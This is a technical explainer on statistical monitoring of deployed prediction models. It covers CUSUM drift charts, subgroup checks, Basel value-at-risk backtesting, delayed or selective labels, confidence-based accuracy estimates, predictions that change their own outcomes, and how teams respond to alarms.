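The team could raise an alarm on any day with nine or more errors in the audit. This would detect the change after about two days on average, but it would raise a false alarm about every 53 days. The rule uses only one day's errors at a time, so eight errors a day for three days wouldn't trigger it, even though that is strong evidence of a problem.

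A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and among the studies that Dolin and colleagues review is one that uses it to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. To set it up, the team chooses a normal error rate and a raised rate that it wants to detect, here 4% and 8.6%. Each audited case then changes a running sum:

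- An error adds ln(0.086/0.04) ≈ 0.765, because errors are 2.15 times as likely at the raised rate.
- A correct case adds ln(0.914/0.96) ≈ −0.049, because correct answers are slightly less likely at the raised rate.
- If the sum would fall below zero, the team sets it to zero.
- If the sum reaches a threshold h, here 5, the chart raises an alarm.

The logarithms turn the multiplication of probabilities into addition. A sum of 5 means the results since the sum was last zero are e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely at the raised rate as at the normal one.

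One error raises the sum from zero to 0.765, and 16 correct cases in a row bring it back to zero. If a second error comes after only five correct cases, the sum is 0.765 − 0.246 + 0.765 = 1.284. Seven errors in quick succession are enough to raise the alarm. Without the floor at zero, months of good performance would build up a large negative sum, which later errors would have to offset before the chart could detect a change.

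At the raised rate, the sum gains an average of

0.086 × 0.765 − 0.914 × 0.049 ≈ 0.0210

per case. At the normal rate, it loses an average of

0.96 × 0.049 − 0.04 × 0.765 ≈ 0.0165

per case, but the floor keeps it near zero. Standard approximations turn these averages into two waiting times:

cases until detection ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.0210

cases between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0165.

For h = 5, the team detects the change after about 190 cases and has a false alarm about every 8,600 cases. At 100 audits a day, these figures are about two days and 86 days. The detection delay assumes that the sum is at zero when the change happens and that outcomes are available immediately.

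The formulas don't account for the last error usually pushing the sum slightly past the threshold. Correcting for this raises the two figures to roughly 200 and 11,000. The correction makes little difference to the choice of threshold, because the normal error rate is rarely known that precisely.

### What a higher threshold costs

| Threshold | Cases until detection | Days | Cases between false alarms | Days |
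|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 1.0 | 970 | 10 |
| 4 | 144 | 1.4 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 5 | 191 | 1.9 | 8,600 | 86 |
| 6 | 239 | 2.4 | 24,000 | 240 |
| 7 | 286 | 2.9 | 66,000 | 660 |

Each extra point on the threshold delays detection by about 48 cases, or half a day, and nearly triples the time between false alarms. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 delays detection by one day and increases the time between false alarms from about three months to nearly two years. During that extra day, the primary model makes about 460 more errors than it normally would. A threshold of 7 is the better choice if those errors do little harm and investigating an alarm is expensive. If each error could injure someone, the team might prefer 4 and investigate a false alarm every month.

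Raising the daily limit from nine errors to ten gives a false alarm about every 146 days and a detection delay of 2.8 days. A CUSUM chart with a threshold of 6 gives fewer false alarms and a shorter delay.

More auditing shortens the delay. With 200 audits a day and a threshold of 5, the team would detect the change in one day, but false alarms would come every 43 days because the team would get through the 8,600 cases between them twice as fast.

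The intervals between false alarms are averages, and actual intervals vary widely. At a threshold of 5, there is about a 30% chance of a false alarm within the first 30 days, so an early false alarm doesn't mean the chart is set up incorrectly.

A wrong reference rate does more damage. Suppose the team estimated the normal error rate from 1,000 labelled cases and got 4%, but the true rate was 5%. A gap that large is quite possible with so few cases. The chart would then raise a false alarm about every 18 days.

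By the same calculation, a rise in the error rate from 4% to only 5% again takes about 18 days to trigger the alarm, because the sum still tends to fall unless the error rate is above 6.0%. A rise to 6% takes about a week to trigger it, and a rise to 15% takes less than a day. A team that needs to detect small rises should set the chart's raised rate closer to the normal rate, although the chart will then react more slowly to large changes.

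All these figures depend on the assumption that errors occur independently. If difficult cases arrive in batches, errors can cluster without any lasting change in the model's performance, making false alarms more frequent. Auditing a random sample of the whole day's cases instead of the first 100 reduces this problem.

### Fixed and adaptive windows

Many drift detectors compare a window of recent cases with the reference period. These detectors are easy to explain, but someone has to choose the window's length. With 1,000 audited cases in the window, chance moves the measured error rate by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. An alarm threshold set three times that far above the normal rate would be 5.9%. After the rise to 8.6%, 100 new cases replace old ones each day and raise the measured rate by 0.46 points, so it reaches the threshold in about four days.

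With a window of 100 cases, the old cases drop out in a day, but the measured error rate is much noisier. The alarm threshold would be 9.9%, which is above the new error rate, so only about 36% of days after the change would trigger an alarm.

Adaptive detectors set the window length automatically. The window grows while results are stable, and the detector repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, the detector reports a change and discards the older part. A long window makes small changes easier to detect, and after a large change the window quickly shrinks to the cases that reflect current conditions. Dolin and colleagues cite a method of this kind for monitoring medical models in real time.

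The drawback of an adaptive detector is that, after a change, it uses the new error rate as its baseline. It can therefore detect whether performance has changed recently, but not whether the model is still as good as when the organisation approved it. A team that uses one should also compare performance with the fixed reference period. CUSUM needs no window, but the team must specify the rates in advance.

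### Failures that the average hides

Suppose one group, such as customers of a newly opened branch, accounts for 500 of the 10,000 cases a day. The primary model's error rate rises from 4% to 20% in this group and stays at 4% for all other cases. The model now makes 100 errors a day in the group and 380 elsewhere, so the overall error rate is 4.8%. The CUSUM chart described earlier would take about 24 days to raise an alarm, and the alarm wouldn't show which group was affected.

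If the model also improved slightly on the other 9,500 cases, making 300 errors instead of 380, the overall error rate would be exactly 4% and a chart of the average would not show the failure. Dolin and colleagues point out that average scores for medical models can also hide worse performance for particular groups of patients.

A separate chart for the group works much better. Each day's random audit includes about five of the group's cases. A chart designed to detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 20% adds ln(0.20/0.04) ≈ 1.61 for each error and subtracts about 0.18 for each correct case. With a threshold of 5, it detects the change after about 23 cases, or less than five days, and has a false alarm about every 260 days. Auditing 20 of the group's cases a day would cut the delay to little more than a day, but the team would have to give those cases less weight when calculating the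 overall error rate, because they would make up a larger share of the audit than of the workload.

Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. If the team divides all the cases into 20 groups of this size and keeps a chart for each, there will be a false alarm about every 13 days. Raising each threshold from 5 to 8 brings the interval back to about 270 days, but detection then takes eight days instead of five. Dolin and colleagues suggest statistical procedures that adjust the thresholds as results come in and limit the proportion of alarms that are false. Limiting that proportion is sensible when the number of monitors changes over time.

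The team also has to decide which groups to check, and checking them separately can miss a failure where they overlap. A model might predict well for older patients and for patients at a particular hospital, but badly for older patients at that hospital. Checking every combination would leave too few cases in each, so it makes sense to start with the groups for which errors would do the most harm or the model had little training data.

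### The Basel test of a bank's loss limit

Banks have tested predictions against outcomes in this way for decades. Each day, a bank's risk model predicts the 99% value-at-risk, a limit that the next day's trading loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A correct model should average 2.5 breaches, or days when the loss exceeds the limit, over 250 trading days (about a year). The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the actual number of breaches into a green zone (up to four), an amber zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or more).

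The probability of landing in each zone depends on how often losses really exceed the limit.

| True breach rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

About 11% of correct models have five or more breaches by chance, while a model with twice the intended breach rate has four or fewer about 44% of the time. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. Rejecting models only at seven or more breaches would exclude just 1.4% of correct ones but accept 76% of those with a breach rate of 2%. The committee therefore decided against a single threshold, and a bank whose model falls in the amber zone can present further evidence about it.

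To calculate how much capital they need, banks multiply the model's risk estimate by a number that rises as a penalty for breaches, from 1.50 in the green zone to 1.70 at five breaches and 2.00 at ten. Five breaches in 250 days suggest a breach rate of 2%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a limit that losses exceed 2% of the time has to be raised by about 14% to reduce the breach rate to 1%. This explains the first increase, from 1.50 to 1.70, which is about 13%.

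A CUSUM chart wouldn't solve the shortage of data. With a threshold of 5, it would need about 1,000 trading days, or four years, to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The running example takes two days because errors there are more common and the team scores 100 cases a day instead of one. When the failures of interest are rare, it helps to also test a more common event. For individual trading desks, the Basel rules add a 97.5% limit, which a correct model should breach about six times a year. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 breaches of the 99% limit or more than 30 of the 97.5% limit in a year. These allowances are generous, since a desk with a true breach rate of 5% at the 99% limit would have about an even chance of passing that part of the test.

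Testing each desk separately is also a subgroup check. According to the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an older version of the rules, results for separate trading units can help trace a problem in the bank's total to its source.

The Basel Committee requires a bank to count breaches twice, once using its actual result and once using the result it would have had if it had not traded that day, because the limit applies only to positions held at the end of the previous day. The larger count decides the zone. Both counts exclude fees, since fees could hide a breach. If positions lose $1.1 million against a limit of $1 million and the bank earns $0.2 million in fees, including the fees would reduce the recorded loss to $0.9 million. A day on which the bank can't calculate the limit or the result also counts as a breach, so a bank can't reduce its count by losing data.

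Counting breaches ignores their size, so a loss of ten times the limit counts the same as a loss just above it. Under the older guidance, supervisors should worry more about the larger loss. The guidance also notes that the test assumes each day is independent. In a market crisis, one sudden change can cause many breaches in a few weeks, and ten breaches with a single cause are weaker evidence about a model than ten with separate causes.

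### Which rules are in force

The Basel Committee's standards have no legal force until countries adopt them, and most large jurisdictions have delayed the latest version. That version applies in the European Union from 1 January 2027, and banks must use the existing market-risk rules until then, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The European Commission has used up its power to postpone the date. In a 2026 document, the Commission says it expects the United Kingdom to apply the part on banks' own models from 2028, and notes that US regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 without a starting date.

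The delays make little difference to the statistics, because the older and newer Basel texts use the same 250-day period and zone boundaries. The 2014 edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations already required banks to count their breaches once a quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

Some banks already under the new version avoid the test by using the standardised approach, which calculates capital from the regulator's formulas instead of the bank's own model. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose this approach.

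US banks have had new guidance on models in general since 17 April 2026. It recommends comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring models in use, but leaves the methods and thresholds to each bank. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 Federal Reserve letter that many articles on model risk still cite. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its own handbook on the subject.

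The Federal Reserve states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI, AI agents, and simple rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If a bank checks a learned fraud model with a fixed rule, the guidance would cover the model but not the rule, even though a fault in either could let fraud through.

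## Checking when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the prediction

The CUSUM chart in the running example detects a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8.6% after about two days, but only if the team learns the right answers immediately. A bank may need weeks to find out which payments were fraudulent, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In a hospital, a prediction can lead doctors to prevent the predicted event.

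### What a 30-day wait costs

Suppose outcomes arrive 30 days after each prediction. When conditions change, the team is still scoring predictions from a month earlier, so the chart shows nothing unusual for 30 days and raises the alarm about two days later. The primary model makes 460 extra errors a day, which adds up to 32 × 460 = 14,720 before the alarm.

Changing the chart's threshold from 5 to 3 or 7 would move the alarm by only about a day, so a team that waits a long time for outcomes may as well choose the higher threshold and have fewer false alarms. The team needs other evidence to detect the change much sooner.

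| Evidence | Alarm after | Extra errors by then | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | 32 days | 14,700 | Outcomes arrive for all audited cases |
| Customers' reports in the first week | 8 days | 3,700 | The usual share of customers report within a week |
| Paid labels, ready the next day | 3 days | 1,400 | Experts can already tell the right answer |
| The model's own confidence | 1 day | 460 | Confidence still matches accuracy |

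### Early signs of the outcome

A proxy outcome is an early event that usually accompanies the one of interest, such as a missed first payment on a loan that later defaults. The first outcomes to arrive can also serve as an early signal. Suppose the cases in the running example are card payments, "yes" means fraud, and 200 of the 400 daily errors are missed frauds. If customers normally report 60% of missed frauds within a week, each day's payments lead to about 120 early reports. After the change, the model misses 430 frauds a day and the early reports rise to 258. Dividing 258 by 0.6 gives the correct total of 430, about three weeks before the final outcomes arrive.

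The calculation assumes that customers keep reporting at the same speed. If the new frauds are small charges that people overlook, customers might report only 28% of them within a week. Each day's payments would then still lead to about 120 early reports, so the team would notice nothing.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) adds that the first frauds reported may be the easiest to recognise, so they may not represent the rest. It also suggests watching complaints and how often staff overrule the model. These signals take days or weeks to appear, and they can change for unrelated reasons, such as a new policy or a staff shortage.

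### Paying for quick labels

The team could instead pay experts to label 100 random cases a day. If the labels are ready the next day, the chart raises the alarm after about three days. At five minutes per case, the labeling is a full-time job for one person. It also works only when an expert can already determine the right answer, as a radiologist can by re-reading a scan. It wouldn't work for predicting loan defaults, because no expert knows which borrowers will default next year.

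Experts make mistakes too. If they mislabel 2% of yes/no cases at random, a model with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have one of

0.04 × 0.98 + 0.96 × 0.02 ≈ 5.8%.

A chart set up for a normal rate of 4% would then raise a false alarm about every eight days. The team can avoid this by measuring the normal rate with labels from the same experts.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

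The quickest way to estimate a model's accuracy is to average its confidence over many cases, which requires no outcomes. A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence implies, so this average should equal its accuracy.

Suppose the primary model is 99% confident on 8,000 of its daily cases and 84% confident on the other 2,000. It should make about 80 + 320 = 400 errors, a rate of 4%. If harder cases become more common and each group now contains 5,000 cases, the expected number of errors rises to 50 + 800 = 850. The team gets this estimated error rate of 8.5% on the first day, and it is close to the true rate of 8.6%.

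*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated on the new cases, and shows how to calculate its uncertainty. If the model's confidence on a case is s, it has probability s of being right, and the error count for that case, 0 or 1, has variance s(1 − s). On a normal day in the example, these variances add up to about 348, so the standard deviation is about 19 errors. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 363 to 437 errors.

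They tested the estimate on simulated predictions that were calibrated by design. It stayed accurate on average in batches of 100 and 500 cases, even as they gradually lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 84%. This confirms the mathematics, but it can't show whether real models stay calibrated when conditions change. In their tests under covariate shift, average confidence often did better than more complex methods, but the best method varied from case to case.

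Concept drift makes the estimate unreliable. If fraudsters start making payments that look exactly like honest ones, the model makes more errors, but its confidence and the estimated error rate of 4% stay the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which applies the same averaging separately to each answer of a safety classifier, warns that the result is guaranteed only while the scores remain calibrated to current traffic.

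### How calibration fails

Neural networks are often overconfident, which makes the estimated accuracy too high. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) that the problem is worse when one answer is much more common than the other. A model trained on such data tends to be too confident in the common answer and not confident enough in the rare one.

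These two errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose the primary model gives 9,000 "no" answers with 99% confidence and 1,000 "yes" answers with 69% confidence. The expected number of errors is 90 + 310 = 400. If 200 of the "no" answers and 200 of the "yes" answers are wrong, this total is correct, but the estimate of 90 missed "yes" cases is less than half the true number.

Li and colleagues correct this by adjusting the confidence for each answer separately until it matches the accuracy on labelled data. They then combine several kinds of confidence score. They report that their tool, MOVAL, reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. In preliminary experiments on chest X-rays, however, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues found no conclusive improvement from adjusting confidence, either overall or for each answer separately (*Label-free estimation of clinically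 relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, 2025).

Flühmann and colleagues trained models to detect three conditions in X-rays from three public collections. When they tested a model on new images from its own collection, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On images from the other collections, the average error was about 5 points. An error of that size could hide most of the rise from 4% to 8.6% in the running example.

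They also added white bars to some images so that the bars usually appeared with the disease. The model learned to rely on them. When they broke this link in the test images, accuracy fell, and the estimates fell too, but not far enough to match it.

All the methods struggled when the researchers changed the prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. Suppose the model's scores are calibrated for a hospital where 38% of patients have it, as in the researchers' original data. An X-ray with a score of 80% then has an 80% chance of showing the condition. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have it, an X-ray with the same score would have a 42% chance, because healthy patients are much more common. The scores are no longer calibrated, even though the disease looks the same. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend using these estimates alongside checks for changes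 in the data.

### A trial of proxy monitoring on fraud data

Solozobov's study, published in April 2026, combines several signals into a score from 0 to 1 for how far a risk team can rely on its evidence while it waits for outcomes. Half of the weight goes to the share of outcomes that have arrived and their age, which the team knows. The other half goes to the model's reliability and the similarity between current and old cases, which the team estimates from proxies.

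The study describes seven kinds of proxy, including disagreement between models, but tests only three: changes in the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty. It uses 590,540 online transactions from a public fraud dataset, divided into a 30-day reference period and five later periods. Solozobov added artificial drift to the later periods and counted it as detected if the combined score was more than 0.05 lower than in the same period without the drift.

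The monitor detected drift in all five periods when the inputs changed, whether or not the fraud labels changed too. When only the labels changed, it detected none. This was certain in advance because the proxies use only the inputs and the model's outputs, which were identical with and without the drift. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a study from American Express, states the same limit for its own method.

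The perfect detection rate for changed inputs is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test compared them with a drift-free version of the same month, which a real team wouldn't have. In the first period, the monitor detected a change that didn't harm the model, whose F1 score was 0.179 with the drift and 0.178 without it.

The score also falls when there is no drift. In a simulation, it dropped below 0.5, the level Solozobov calls insufficient, after about 32 days without new outcomes. This is largely because the formula reduces the value of old outcomes by about 2% a day, a rate Solozobov chose. A team can therefore use a low score as a reminder that its evidence is out of date, but not as evidence that the model has got worse. Solozobov concludes that teams still need to check real outcomes regularly.

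### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label.

Suppose a lender uses a model to accept 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 665 of them repay. The model was right about 95% of the people it accepted. From its records, the lender can tell only that the model's accuracy across all 1,000 applicants is between 66.5%, if all 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 96.5%, if none would have. The lender also can't detect a change among the rejected applicants. If a group that used to default becomes reliable, the model will keep rejecting its members and the lender will never record an error.

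The most direct remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random. Suppose 20% of them would default. A random sample of 300 would measure this rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, but about 60 of the 300 would default. Those defaults would cost the bank money and can leave borrowers with debts they can't pay. The bank can limit the harm by offering small loans. The choice must be random because loan officers would probably choose the most promising applicants, which would lead the bank to underestimate the default rate.

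A team can sometimes estimate missing outcomes by using existing differences between decision-makers. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method for bail decisions that uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. If cases are assigned to judges at random, the most lenient judge's records can be used to estimate how many defendants detained by stricter judges would have complied with their bail terms. The method doesn't work for defendants whom every judge would detain, because there are no outcomes for similar people who were released.

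### Why agreed cases need a random audit

A team creates its own selective labels if it reviews only the cases on which the primary model and the checker disagree. In the running example with an error correlation of φ = 0.3, the models disagree on 673 cases a day. Reviewing all of them reveals 236 of the primary model's errors but misses the 164 cases that both models get wrong, which are among the roughly 9,330 on which they agree. If the team assumed the primary model was right whenever the checker agreed, it would estimate the model's error rate at 2.4% instead of 4%.

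Now suppose conditions change and all 460 extra errors are joint errors. The true error rate more than doubles, but the team's measurements stay the same because the models still disagree on 673 cases and the reviewers still find 236 errors.

A random audit of agreed cases would reveal the change, because the share of them that are wrong rises from about 1.8% to 6.7%. If the team labeled 100 agreed cases a day and the labels were available immediately, a CUSUM chart designed for these two rates, with a threshold of 5, would raise an alarm after about one day.

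The same audit corrects the estimate of total errors. In normal conditions, 30 days of auditing gives 3,000 labelled cases, enough to estimate the joint errors at 164 a day, give or take about 44. Adding the 236 daily errors from the disputed cases gives the correct total of about 400 a day. The team shouldn't pool the two sets of labels, because it reviews disputed cases at a much higher rate.

Auditing only the cases where the models agree but have low confidence would save effort, but it could miss the most dangerous errors, which both models make confidently. Reviewers should label each case before they see the models' answers, since seeing two matching answers may bias their labels.

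### Text without a single right answer

A model that writes text or code often has no single outcome to compare with its output, and a user who gets a poor answer may leave without reporting it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has twice published accounts of a drop in their quality. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's responses worse between August and early September 2025. Users began reporting problems in early August. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. The article also reports that Anthropic admitted it took too long to notice the problems.

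The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers a separate episode in spring 2026. Three changes affected Claude Code, a programming tool, and two related products, but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) adds that the model weights were also unaffected. The fault lay in the products built around the model, so tests that sent questions to the model through the API would have missed it. Teams should test the whole product the way customers use it.

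InfoQ also reports that each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms. An average over all requests can hide such a fault, so it helps to keep separate results for each product, software version and type of server.

Teams can also use proxy outcomes, such as whether generated code passes its tests or how often users ask the same question again. These are available quickly but measure only part of quality. Code can pass a weak test and still be wrong, and users may repeat a question because their needs have changed. People can measure quality more directly by rating a random sample of answers against fixed criteria, without knowing which day or version each answer came from.

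### Predictions that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a heart attack. The prediction is correct, so 40 of them would have a heart attack without treatment. The hospital treats everyone with a risk above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so only 20 patients have a heart attack.

The model now looks badly wrong, because it predicted twice as many heart attacks as occurred. A drift alarm would probably sound, even though the model was right and the treatment worked.

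Retraining the model on these outcomes would make matters worse. Unless the new model took the treatment into account, it would predict a 20% risk for such patients, which is below the hospital's threshold. The next 100 would then go untreated, and 40 of them would have a heart attack. A third model trained on those outcomes would predict 40% again, and the cycle would repeat, with 20 avoidable heart attacks in every second group of 100.

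In 2019, Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned that successful prognostic models would become less accurate in this way. Models can also learn the effects of care that doctors already provide. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The hospital had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Doctors who relied on such a model to decide whom to send home could have discharged some of the patients who most needed care.

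Treatment can also hide real drift. Suppose the untreated risk of similar patients rises from 40% to 80% while the model still predicts 40%. If treatment halves the risk, 40 of 100 treated patients have a heart attack, as predicted. The model looks accurate although it underestimates the untreated risk by half.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it describes. Suppose a model predicts a 90% risk of death for each of 100 intensive-care patients, but their true risk with full treatment is 60%. Doctors trust the model and withdraw treatment, and 90 patients die. The outcomes match the predictions, so the check finds no error, but 30 of those patients would have survived with full treatment. Retraining on these records would reinforce the mistake.

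Similarly, a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers risky makes their loans harder to repay, which can cause some of them to default.

In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a deployed model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk. They also showed that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding on treatment. If patients with a predicted risk of 40% still have the event 40% of the time once doctors use the model, acting on the predictions hasn't changed their outcomes. Good calibration after deployment can therefore mean that a model isn't preventing the harm it was meant to prevent, even though a monitoring team would normally welcome it.

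### Finding out what would have happened

To judge the heart-attack model, the hospital needs to know how many patients would have had a heart attack without treatment. It has three main ways to estimate this.

The easiest method is to record who received treatment and adjust for its known effect. If 20 of 100 treated patients have a heart attack and treatment halves the risk, 20 / 0.5 = 40 would have had one without treatment. The answer depends heavily on the size of the effect. If treatment reduces the risk by only 30%, the number would have been about 29, and the model did overestimate the risk. Clinical trials can provide the size of the effect, but it may differ for the hospital's own patients.

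A holdout group gives more direct evidence. The hospital chooses some patients at random and doesn't show their predictions to the doctors, so the model can't influence their care. If doctors wouldn't treat these patients without seeing a prediction, their outcomes show the untreated risk. Measuring a 40% risk to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 high-risk patients. Treatment would have prevented about 74 heart attacks among them, so withholding the predictions is hard to justify if doctors already know that the treatment works. In a group of 37, treatment would have prevented about seven heart attacks, but the estimate would be accurate only to within 16 points.

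Holdout groups are easier to defend if nobody knows whether the treatment works or if there isn't enough of it for everyone. They are also acceptable when errors do little harm. For example, a streaming service that offers discounts to customers who seem likely to leave can withhold the offer from a random 1% of them and count how many cancel.

If a holdout group would be unethical, the hospital can try to estimate the untreated risk from patients whom doctors chose not to treat. A simple comparison is misleading because doctors usually treat the sickest patients first. Suppose the 100 patients include 50 severe cases with a 60% untreated risk and 50 mild cases with a 20% untreated risk, so the average is 40%. This time the doctors treat 40 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones.

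| Untreated patients | Number | Heart attacks | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10 | 6 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Mild | 40 | 8 | 1.25 | 50 | 10 |
| **Total** | 50 | 14 | | 100 | 40 |

Among the untreated patients, 14 of 50 have a heart attack, or 28%, which makes the model's 40% look too high. Statisticians can correct this by weighting each untreated patient by one divided by their probability of going untreated. Only one in five severe cases went untreated, so each untreated severe case counts as five patients. The weighted result is 40 heart attacks in 100 patients, which matches the prediction.

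This method works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' risk. If doctors also noticed that some patients looked frail but didn't write it down, the estimate would still be wrong. The estimate is also less certain than the 100 patients in the last column suggest, because one more heart attack among the ten untreated severe cases would raise it from 40% to 45%. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, and no weighting could estimate their risk.

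## Responding to an alarm and refining the models

When the primary model and the checker disagree, the system needs a rule for handling that one case, often within seconds. When the error rate rises, the team needs to decide separately whether and how to keep using the model. They can usually take hours or days to decide, and should find the cause before changing the model.

### What to do with a disputed case

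The system can withhold its answer, use a cautious default or ask a person. Suppose again that the cases in the running example are card payments. With an error correlation of φ = 0.3, the models disagree on 673 payments a day. The primary model is wrong on 236 of these and the checker is wrong on the rest. If each model's errors are split evenly between missed frauds and false alarms, about half of the 673 payments are fraudulent.

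| Rule for disputed payments | Frauds let through | Honest payments blocked | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the primary model | 118 | 118 | None |
| Block the payment | 0 | 336 | None |
| Ask a reviewer who is right 95% of the time | 17 | 17 | 56 hours |

Compared with following the primary model, blocking every disputed payment stops 118 more frauds and blocks 218 more honest payments. It is the better rule if a missed fraud does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a blocked honest payment. None of the rules affects the 164 joint errors.

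Withholding the answer works only if waiting is safe. A bank can hold a payment while it asks the cardholder to confirm it. A heart monitor should sound an alarm whenever its two models disagree, because going silent could leave a patient in danger.

### The reviewers' queue

At five minutes per case, reviewing 673 payments takes 56 hours a day, or seven full-time reviewers. They find one of the primary model's errors every 14 minutes on average. Reviewing random payments would take about two hours per error.

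The queue of payments awaiting review can grow just when the model gets worse. Suppose the primary model's errors rise from 400 to 860 a day and the checker exposes 270 of the 460 extra errors. The models now disagree on 943 payments a day, but the seven reviewers can handle only 673. After ten days, 2,700 payments are waiting, which is four days' work.

The system needs an order for reviewing flagged cases and a default action for those that nobody reviews in time. A simple priority score multiplies the chance that the primary model is wrong by the cost of the error. A $2,000 payment with a 20% chance of being a missed fraud has an expected loss of $400, so it should be reviewed before a $50 payment with a 60% chance, which has an expected loss of $30.

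### Finding the cause

The same alarm can have causes that need different responses. Leest and colleagues describe a shopping site whose model predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits from younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the team should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the team should retrain the model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the records, the team should repair the pipeline. Page visits alone can't show which of these happened, but error logs, the marketing calendar and news of competitors might.

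It makes sense to check the causes in this order:

| Possible cause | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Recompute some inputs from the original records, and look for missing values and recent software changes | Repair the pipeline and rerun the affected cases |
| Sensor | Compare it with another instrument or a known reference | Stop using it until someone has repaired or recalibrated it |
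| Changed population | Compare the mix of cases, and the error rate within each kind of case | Restrict use, recalibrate, or collect training data on the new cases |
| Changed relation between input and answer | Look for a higher error rate on the same kinds of case | Retrain on recent outcomes |
| Faulty checker | Label a sample of disputed cases | Repair or replace the checker |

Pipeline tests come first because they take little effort and need no labels. Retraining before running them could also teach the model to rely on corrupted data.

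The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) compares incoming observations with its own short forecasts and has recorded examples of several of these causes. In July 2025, it corrected a wrong viewing angle in data from the satellite instrument AMSR2. The angle had been wrong since February 2023, when the European satellite agency EUMETSAT made an undocumented change.

A problem with a satellite instrument called ATMS set off severe warnings on 19 April 2013. According to ECMWF, the Moon had entered the view that the instrument uses to calibrate itself. ECMWF relied on quality flags supplied with the data to remove readings affected in this way, but the method for flagging the Moon was still under development.

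Unusual conditions can also produce large differences between forecasts and satellite data when no instrument is broken. In October 2018, ECMWF traced some to low methane and relatively high temperatures in the stratosphere over Antarctica. ECMWF warns that upgrades to its own forecasting system can suddenly change these differences too, even if the satellites are working as before.

Labels help to distinguish a change in the population from a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In the earlier example, the primary model makes 400 errors a day on 8,000 easy cases and 2,000 hard ones, with error rates of 1% and 16%. If the mix changes to 5,000 of each and the error rates stay the same, it makes 850 errors a day. If the mix stays the same but the error rate on hard cases rises to 39%, it makes 860. These totals are similar, but labelling 100 hard cases would reveal about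 16 errors in the first situation and 39 in the second.

Errors may rise within a group because it contains a new kind of case that the team hasn't separated out, even if the relation between inputs and right answers hasn't changed. The team should examine the errors before deciding that this relation has changed.

### Finding out which model is wrong

Suppose the number of disagreements rises from 673 to 943 a day. Either the primary model or the checker could have caused the increase by making 270 new errors a day on cases that the other gets right. The disagreement rate is the same either way, so further comparison of the two outputs can't identify the faulty model.

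A small labelled sample can show which model has got worse. The primary model is normally wrong in 35% of disputes. That share rises to 54% (506 out of 943) if the primary model has got worse, and falls to 25% (236 out of 943) if the checker has. In 50 randomly chosen disputes, the primary model should therefore be wrong about 27 times in the first case and 13 times in the second. Chance usually moves these numbers by only three or four, so about four hours of labelling will normally be enough to tell the two cases apart.

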